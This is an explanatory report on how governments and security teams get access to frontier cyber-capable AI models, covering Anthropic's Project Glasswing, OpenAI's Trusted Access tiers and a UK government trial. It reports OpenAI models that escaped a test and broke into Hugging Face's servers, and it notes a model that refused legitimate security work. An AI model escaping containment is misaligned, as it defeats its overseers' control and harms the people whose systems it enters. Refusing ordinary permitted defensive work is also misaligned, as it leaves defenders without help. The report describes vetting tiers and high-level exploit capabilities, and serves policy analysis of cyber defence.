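# Government partnerships with AI developers for cyber defence, and the risks of late access to new models

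## Why governments want new AI models early, and what kinds of access there are

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few mostly American developers make them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI presented models that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write the code to exploit them. Both companies thought the models too risky for general sale and at first shared them only with organisations they trusted. Governments run a lot of software, much of it old, and their citizens depend on banks, hospitals and power grids that also rely on software. Officials had to ask the companies for early access, which they wanted so they could learn what the models could do and use them to repair public systems.

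Two public institutes specialise in testing such models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Defending networks is mostly the job of other agencies: the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Britain, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). These agencies and their Canadian and New Zealand counterparts cooperate as part of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

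### How a flaw becomes an exploit or a patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use to get into a system, and an exploit is the code an attacker writes to do this. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, distinguishes zero-days, which have no fix, from known flaws, for which the vendor has issued a fix, called a patch. A patch protects only the machines that have it installed, and its publication alerts attackers to the flaw, who then look for machines without it. According to the NCSC, the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days by 2025.

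Attackers and defenders find software flaws in much the same way. They read the code, or feed the program malformed input until it crashes, and then work out whether the crash could give an outsider control. An attacker builds an exploit and keeps the flaw secret, while a defender reports it to the vendor, whose engineers write, test and release a patch. Every organisation that runs the software then has its own work to do. The steps in the NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services* are identifying the organisation's systems, detecting flaws, deciding which matter most, fixing them and verifying the fix.

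A model that finds software flaws therefore helps both defenders and attackers. If it reports that a function writes past the end of its memory, a developer can use the report to fix the flaw and an intruder can use it to break in. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, New Zealand's NCSC says of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that developers can use such a model to check their own code before they ship it, and that malicious actors can use the same discoveries to attack faster and more widely.

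The price of finding and exploiting software flaws has fallen. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Aybars Tuncdogan writes that an exploit for an unknown browser flaw could previously cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, and that specialists often took months or years to find and weaponise such a flaw. A lot of mediocre software was safe mainly because few people had the skill and patience to break it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that frontier models could reportedly cut the work from months to hours.

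### Three kinds of access

A government body may test a model before launch, while the developer still has time to add safeguards, to find out whether the model can, for example, break into a defended network. Developers often do not know this in advance. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the overall ability of new models rises fairly predictably, but individual skills jump unevenly, and there is no agreed way to predict which skill will jump next.

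Developers grant this access, usually by agreement. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI examine models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A US executive order the following month set up a voluntary scheme of up to 30 days' access. British officials also rely on developers' consent. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap.

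Defender access lets vetted organisations use a restricted model to find and fix flaws in systems they are responsible for. The developer picks the organisations, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing, though governments have tried to influence the choice. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported in May 2026 that the White House had said it opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos with another 70 organisations, in addition to the 50 that already had it. The White House cited national security and concern that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the government as well as everyone else.

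Ordinary commercial access gives any paying customer the model with its safeguards on, under the company's terms of sale. A state can also take this access away. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Senator Warner's office (2026) cited the episode as raising concerns about process and transparency. Even without such an order, the model may be of little use to a paying customer for security work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren notes the criticism that one of the two models, Fable 5, refused cyber-related questions and redirected users to weaker models.

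The AI company Hugging Face ran into this problem while responding to a break-in on its servers, which it disclosed in July 2026. The intruder turned out to be a set of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts that the security team wanted AI help to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant submitting attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work. The team then used a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of a company that sells planning software to military commands, and acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules. Still, the case shows that access is not only a matter of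 timing, since Hugging Face's staff needed a model that would do the work rather than a newer one.

In practice, people conflate these kinds of access. CSIS treats the 30 days in the American order as a period for officials to check for dangerous capabilities. *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank, treats the same 30 days as a head start for federal defenders. A month may well be enough to test a model but far too short to repair a government's networks, so it matters a good deal which reading officials adopt.

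### The argument for timely access

Officials and companies state the conclusion more often than the argument. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 to put the most advanced systems "into the hands of America's warfighters and intelligence professionals", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). OpenAI, which has models to sell, argued in a letter on computing capacity that the US government needs the means to run such models itself, and "at the right time". The Foundation for American Innovation comes closer to giving reasons: defenders need the best models before adversaries and criminals learn to use the same capabilities. Written out, the argument goes like this:

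1. New models find flaws that older models and human reviewers have missed.
2. Attackers will soon have similar tools.
3. Repair takes time.
4. Therefore a defender who gets a new model late leaves systems exposed that earlier access would have helped to protect.

The best-known evidence that newer models find more flaws comes from the browser Firefox. An earlier Claude Opus model found 22 security flaws in it, and Mythos Preview reportedly helped to find 271. Tuncdogan cautions in a RUSI commentary that 14 of the 22 were high severity, while the severity of the 271 was not public. Not every flaw gives an attacker a way in, but the increase is still large, and practitioners describe something similar. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June 2026 that models were finding flaws within the UK government that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts,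 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*).

It is harder to say how soon attackers will catch up. According to CSIS, most assessments suggest that China either has comparable capabilities already or will have them in slightly less than a year. AISI has tried to measure the lag for open-weight models directly. Past forecasts have underestimated how fast capabilities would advance. In May 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, yet in 2026 ASD was already warning that models could chain tasks into an end-to-end autonomous intrusion. ASD also said, in remarks reported in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, that it was no longer safe to assume hostile actors would lag the frontier by many months.

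ASD's reason was that researchers had reproduced many of the Mythos discoveries with cheap open-weight models. Defenders therefore can't count on a long head start, but the case for getting the newest model is also weaker, because they can download the cheap ones too. How much weaker depends on how the researchers set up their tests, since finding a flaw is much easier for a model given the right few hundred lines of code than for one that must search a whole browser.

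The least controversial premise is that repairs take time. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all kinds of software, according to Computer Weekly. CSIS expects water and power utilities, small firms and volunteer-run open-source projects to lag, because they lack money, urgency and technical staff, and because some industrial control systems need bespoke repairs. In *When AI leaves the lab*, officials running a UK government pilot report that reviewing and patching had to fit around human processes without overwhelming them.

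Slow repair is a reason to give early access, but it also limits the benefit. If a utility already has a six-month backlog of patches, getting a flaw-finding model a month sooner mostly makes the backlog longer. Early access seems most useful to organisations that can act on what they find, especially vendors whose patches protect all their customers. A town's water company may benefit more if its supplier has the model than if it has the model itself.

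### The economic version

The same reasoning applies to private firms, though the losses differ. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) lists financial loss, regulatory penalties and disruption among the risks of faster exploitation. Finance ministries and bank regulators were worried about Mythos within weeks of its appearance. On this argument, a bank or utility that gets a model late is in the same position as a government department that does, and its customers bear part of the loss.

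Another argument is about economic competitiveness. The UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December 2026 that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). American critics of government gatekeeping worry instead about the developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that developers earn their money in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. His argument concerns losses to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would apply even if there were no cyberattacks.

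CSIS, Tuncdogan and the Foundation for American Innovation, who make the leading arguments for early access, all say that delay is dangerous, but none estimates how much harm a month of delay would do. An estimate would require knowing which flaws a defender would have found in that month, which of them it would have fixed, and which of those an attacker would otherwise have used. Even the simplest input is missing, because the United States, as Ondrejka points out, does not measure how long an authorised defender waits for the best available tool.

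### Access as a security question

When governments accept an argument of this kind, political scientists call it securitisation. The term means recasting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures and a narrower circle of decision-makers. Louise Marie Hurel applies the idea to frontier models in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Language that frames AI this way is easy to find. Woollacott's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* (2026) reports that Narayan has called frontier AI "a question of national security". The American executive order frames AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

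Hurel accepts that some of this attention is warranted but objects to who decides, and on what terms. Under the American order, a classified threshold determines which models the government sees first, whereas the European Union's AI Act gives officials a published legal basis for demanding access. The Trump administration's framework was also still unpublished in October 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework barred developers from sharing models with other governments.

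### Two doubts

Basic security may matter more than the newest model. Although the Five Eyes agencies are alarmed about AI, they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that success would come from "getting the basics right", which means exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, replacing unsupported software, using strong authentication and rehearsing plans for a breach. This advice is old; in a 2022 NCSC notice, Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said that attackers hardly need sophisticated tools when they can exploit publicly known flaws. Hurel fears that attention to frontier models will crowd out this work. Basic security does not remove zero-days, but it can keep an intruder who uses one from getting far. For an agency with a fixed budget and many unpatched servers, it is at least an open question whether a frontier model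 should come first.

The other doubt about early release is that it also helps attackers. Every additional user is another account to steal, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours early access, cites reports that unauthorised people had already gained access to Mythos through a contractor's systems. It also warns that defenders' reports, which list unrepaired flaws, could show an adversary where to attack. Tuncdogan is less worried about the long run. When hacking tools such as Metasploit became widely available in the 2000s, both attackers and defenders adopted them, and they became standard for both. If AI models follow the same pattern, the dangerous period is the one before defenders adapt. Wider access could shorten that period or make it worse, depending on who gets the model first and how quickly they can patch.

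## Company-run access for defenders: Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. It gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms. A week later OpenAI released a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, but let anyone apply for access. The model would do more for applicants who could prove more about themselves.

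### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic based its case for withholding Mythos Preview on a few weeks of testing, in which the model identified thousands of zero-days, nearly all without human steering. They included some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had hit five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. This is probably the most worrying result, because minor flaws are common and it used to take a specialist to see how they combine.

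Maintainers had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that keeps the flaw secret for now but lets the company prove later that it knew about it.

Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's partners up to $100 million of free use between them, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, promised a public report within 90 days, and suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run the work. Eight months later, Anthropic was still running the programme itself.

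### Ten thousand flaws, and how many got fixed

Anthropic reported in its update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs network services for a large share of the web, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

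This total is hard to check because Anthropic gave no full breakdown by partner and did not explain who had rated the severity of the flaws. Apart from examples such as Mozilla, which fixed all 271 of the flaws it found in Firefox, Anthropic also did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed. The good reason for keeping details of unpatched flaws secret doesn't really apply to a count of repairs.

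Anthropic documented its own scan of open-source software much better. It ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. About 90% of the checked reports therefore described real flaws, but the model had overrated the severity of nearly a third of those flaws. Anthropic used these rates to project a total of about 3,900 high or critical flaws, an estimate that relies on the unchecked reports being similar to the checked ones.

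By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent (maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw is published), that some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and that the people doing the repairs had too much work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

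Later figures allow a rough test of the first explanation. Alan Coopersmith, a contributor to a mailing list on open-source security, copied the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, which counts flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, with 97 known to be patched. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May, 967 of the May flaws would still have no known fix more than five months later, well past the 90 days. Silent fixes must account for some of these, but they seem unlikely to account for most.

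Companies repairing their own code did better. Customers of Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model. Anthropic says this is mainly because a firm can change its own software at once, while an outsider who finds a flaw in a volunteer project has to report it and wait. This is a reason to give flaw-finding models to those who can change the code, even if others would suffer more from an attack.

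### From 50 partners to 200

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The White House had opposed a smaller expansion in the spring. Anthropic said this one followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners, including the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the new members' sectors. Many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

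The announcement named none of the 150 new organizations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The following week, Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that BT, the telecoms company, was the first British firm to join publicly. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, at least two US government bodies already had Mythos Preview in April, and the NSA was testing it.

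Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools. It wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards a general release would require. These were hard to make both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers can make the same request.

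A week later Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to the general public. It seems to have managed this by screening requests broadly rather than precisely. In *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), published the same day by the news site Axios, Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn said that the company was being deliberately conservative in what it redirected to an older model, and that some legitimate security work would be redirected too. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, until a US export order interrupted access to both models later that month.

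In August Anthropic tried to widen access without letting more people prompt the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from a user who can type anything and steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch, gets much less that could be used in an attack. The company therefore ran Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, where enterprise customers could use it to scan their own code and get a list of flaws and fixes, and began working with security vendors to build the model into their products. It also set up a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help open-source projects to patch.

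On 6 October Anthropic opened its strongest models to applicants through an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which had previously loosened safeguards only on less capable models. Glasswing members were to move into the program's top tier. Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*) and costs about a third of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

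### OpenAI's route, step by step

OpenAI started before Anthropic and with less publicity. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The pilot was meant to keep safeguards on by default and relax them for users the company had checked.

The April release added levels of verification, and users who passed the highest got access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. Individuals proved their identity on a website and companies applied through their OpenAI representative, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). About 40 organisations were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), and OpenAI presented its own approach as more open.

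In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026), OpenAI gave an example of what each access level allows. A user asks for working exploit code for a publicly known flaw, to check that a fix works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a tool that detects vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a server to test it on. When the user then asks for the exploit to be run against a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses, but the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. OpenAI said it had trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

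OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and AISI to test its abilities and safeguards. In the week after the launch, it showed the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington, began briefing the other Five Eyes countries and worked with US states on getting them access. Government applicants got no priority at that stage, and a source told Axios that they went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

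By June OpenAI was bringing these efforts together under the name Daybreak, with security companies as partners. Until then, approved organisations had mostly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test. The new partner programme let security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they sold (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). OpenAI also helped fund Patch the Planet, a project founded with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers deal with the flaws that AI tools find.

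*Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which OpenAI published on 8 July, says that over the previous month the company had set up Trusted Access partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions such as ENISA. It separately describes a growing partnership with Britain on cyber matters and testing. The statement also repeats three limits from OpenAI's contract with the US Department of War, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It does not say whether a partner government gets a new model any sooner than a bank does.

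The current tiers date from 10 August. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters that screen security requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, which at that time meant the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them and its predecessor 57.3%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%, or 2% with Blue access.

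The Blue tier can still be useful despite its small gain, because the test covers only the more dangerous end of security work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said Blue closed the gap that had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use frontier models during the break-in at their company.

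By late November the gap had partly reopened. According to OpenAI, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models, but only Red did so on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and both versions of Astra, a more powerful line. A hospital's incident team with Blue access could therefore use the newest models with their standard safeguards, but had to go back to an older model for work those safeguards block. Launch dates do not show this kind of delay in access. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

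### Who gets in, and on what terms

Anthropic began by choosing partners and OpenAI by taking applications, but their systems are now similar. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and OpenAI's system has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Stated review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Two days |
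| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | No target |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, incident response, checking patches | None given |
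| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | None given |

Anthropic publishes more detailed criteria than OpenAI. A government team that wants Red Team Access must give its name, leader and rough headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also supply one piece of evidence of skill, which can be staff certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A commercial testing firm can qualify by showing, for example, that it was recently credited with discovering a flaw. Applicants at every tier must follow rules for their own security, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days.

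Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, together with the US government, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. The US government therefore has a say in whether a European grid operator may test its own network with the fewest restrictions. Anthropic moved Glasswing's existing members into this tier, but new applicants must show which tasks they cannot do in the tier below.

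OpenAI's published criteria are looser. They cover identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is reasonable for a scarce resource, but it favours a security vendor with thousands of customers over a town council with one network. Individuals need a paid account and a physical security key. Buying a contract does not guarantee access, and applicants need another approval on top of Red to use the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

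Neither company describes a formal appeals process. A rejected applicant to Anthropic can try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and keeps any lower tier it has qualified for. In its overview, OpenAI tells approved users to contact support if the model wrongly blocks a defensive request, but mentions no similar option for rejected applicants. Each company reviews its own decisions. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A private firm may set such terms, but they are awkward for a public agency whose repair work depends on the model.

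Data retention is a further difficulty for governments. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, according to the product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers are exempt, and the company is preparing a version that keeps the records on the customer's own storage. Until that version is available, an agency that scans its systems under the default rule leaves a record of its unrepaired flaws with an American company. Anthropic has reason to monitor use because a stolen Mythos account would be valuable, but the monitoring moves some of the risk onto the customer.

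### Competing for governments

Anthropic and OpenAI want the same public-sector customers. Two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI was demonstrating GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal officials. At the time, a dispute with the Pentagon was hampering Anthropic's sales to the US government. Axios reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the audience that OpenAI's approach would give more organisations, such as local water utilities, access to advanced tools. OpenAI's partnerships with foreign governments date from about the time of the export order against Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that the order led to the partnerships, but it gave foreign governments an obvious reason to sign up a second American supplier.

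Anthropic has competed on price. According to its list of *Partnerships*, a 27 October agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, gives government partners 40% off Claude.

Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI should help public buyers by lowering prices and giving an agency an alternative if one company refuses it. It offers less protection against losing access, because both companies are subject to the US government. In the last week of June, while Anthropic was still negotiating over its newest models, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a preview for selected users, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). A country that had bought from both companies would have had trouble with both at the same time.

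### Large firms first

*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 early participants in OpenAI's Trusted Access. Eight are large financial companies, such as Bank of America, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, and most of the others are technology or security firms. The list includes none of the water utilities Lehane mentioned. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Glasswing, and the first organisations to get both models were those already best able to defend themselves.

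Giving access to vendors such as Cisco is easy to justify because their patches protect their customers. The case is weaker for a bank searching its internal software, since the benefit goes mostly to the bank and its customers. A failure at JPMorgan Chase would spread to others, but an organisation's size is a different criterion from how many others its work protects, and the early lists mix the two.

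At least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, and about a quarter of those involved an attacker exploiting a vulnerability, according to Verizon figures cited by Axios. Cost keeps many of these firms from using frontier models even when they are eligible. Since October, individuals and small teams have been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest tier on an ordinary paid plan, but a company with no security staff still has nobody to fill in the application or act on the model's findings.

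Such companies are more likely to use these models through products they buy. OpenAI has let Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its models into security products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic allows products in which the customer cannot instruct the model directly, and approves each one separately. This is probably the quickest way to reach small firms and local authorities, but they have to pay a vendor for protection it can offer because it was on an access list.

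### What it is worth to be chosen

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before the June expansion. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI kingmakers because security companies, which used to compete on staff, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. It added that selective access lets the two developers earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals, at a time when both were considering going public.

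Security firms behave as though admission has commercial value. When ArmorCode was admitted to Anthropic's verification programme in August, the trade press reported it as company news (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). Cycode, which sells tools for securing software development, issued its own announcement. Such notices mostly show that the firm passed a check on its identity and intended use, though customers may well read them as a seal of quality.

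Anthropic also has a potential conflict of interest, because it sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan code and suggest patches, and decides which other companies may sell services built on the same model. Nobody has shown that it has used this power to favour its own product. A competition authority would still want to know how Anthropic separates the two roles, because a rival that waits months for approval loses customers whatever the reason for the delay.

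Some evidence suggests that outsiders can keep up. Aisle, an AI security company that combines several models, some of them open-weight, found six of 18 vulnerabilities recently disclosed in the widely used program curl, while Mythos Preview found one. The comparison, reported by Axios, covers only one small batch from one program and gives no information about how much effort went into using either tool. Still, it fits with what practitioners say about the importance of the software around a model, which decides where the model looks and checks what it reports.

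### The case for restriction, and the critics

Anthropic argues that restricting access gives the maintainers of the most important software a tool that attackers will lack until another developer releases a comparable model without adequate safeguards. Giving fewer users access also leaves fewer accounts to steal.

OpenAI also accepts that the head start is short, but concludes that it is better to check many applicants than to select a few, because a few dozen organisations cannot make full use of that time on everyone's behalf. It concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and from the models' own misbehaviour. In one of its examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber supplies a program, on request, that gets round the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the browser's stored logins. Both a security tester and a thief might need that program, so preventing misuse depends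 almost entirely on vetting users.

Critics outside the two companies tend to doubt that access matters so much. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud who now works in venture capital, told Axios that companies shut out of Mythos could run an ordinary model on their code and would still find "a ton of vulnerabilities". Trey Ford of Bugcrowd, a company that pays outside researchers to find flaws, said in CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown*, "The bottleneck was never the AI model". In a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, three security bodies said organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term as attackers exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

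Anthropic agrees with much of this. It wrote in May that generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting them. If this is right, restricting access hinders attackers more than defenders, because a defender can start repairs with a list of flaws, while an attacker needs a working exploit. This is a good argument for Anthropic's original policy, but it also suggests that the rush to join was overdone.

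Some defenders need the restricted abilities. A team with a thousand reported flaws has to know which ones an intruder could use, and the surest way to find out is to try exploiting them. Incident responders like those at Hugging Face also need these abilities. The tiers serve these defenders best.

The reason for restriction has also shifted since April. Anthropic first withheld a model that was much better at hacking than anything on sale. Now the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic reports that on one of its cyber tests, its general model Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with safeguards removed, against 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Because products that anyone can buy already contain the advanced abilities, the restriction now depends on how well the safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them and how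 carefully the companies decide who can use the models without them.

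## The British government's trial of frontier models on its own code

On 22 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the British security minister asked the companies that make such models to help defend the country. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, told an industry audience in Glasgow that buying off-the-shelf products would not protect the most important state systems. He wanted companies and the government to develop AI that could find and repair flaws in critical networks on its own, faster than any human team. The government would contribute classified intelligence about attackers, and the companies would contribute engineers. Computer Weekly reported that the plan was already nicknamed the "national cyber shield".

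Jarvis gave no budget or date for the shield and said a formal agenda would follow. The £90 million he announced the same day was not for the shield. According to its press release, the UK Government will spend that money through existing schemes over three years to strengthen cyber resilience, including among small and medium-sized businesses.

By mid-June the government had results from a more modest project, in which staff from nine public bodies spent a month using frontier models to look for flaws in code they had already published.

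### The agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When Jarvis spoke, Britain already had a memorandum of understanding with each of the three leading developers. The memoranda are voluntary, have no legal force, and predate Mythos.

Anthropic signed first, in February 2025. Under the UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information online, and Anthropic would continue its research with AISI on the security risks of AI systems. The memorandum doesn't mention defending government networks. The government later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for the GOV.UK website, starting with advice for jobseekers. Anthropic says the project builds on the memorandum.

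The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. Under it, OpenAI and the technology department would look for uses of advanced models across government, possibly including defence and security, and might set up a programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Most of the specific items are things the partnership "may" include. Some civil servants were already using OpenAI's models by then through Humphrey, a set of administrative tools, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government signs partnership with OpenAI*.

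Google DeepMind's December 2025 agreement comes closest to what Jarvis asked for. The UK Government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for 36 months and provides for "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, but only for AISI. Google DeepMind also agrees to explore AI-based approaches to national cyber resilience with the government, including ways to find and deal with threats at scale.

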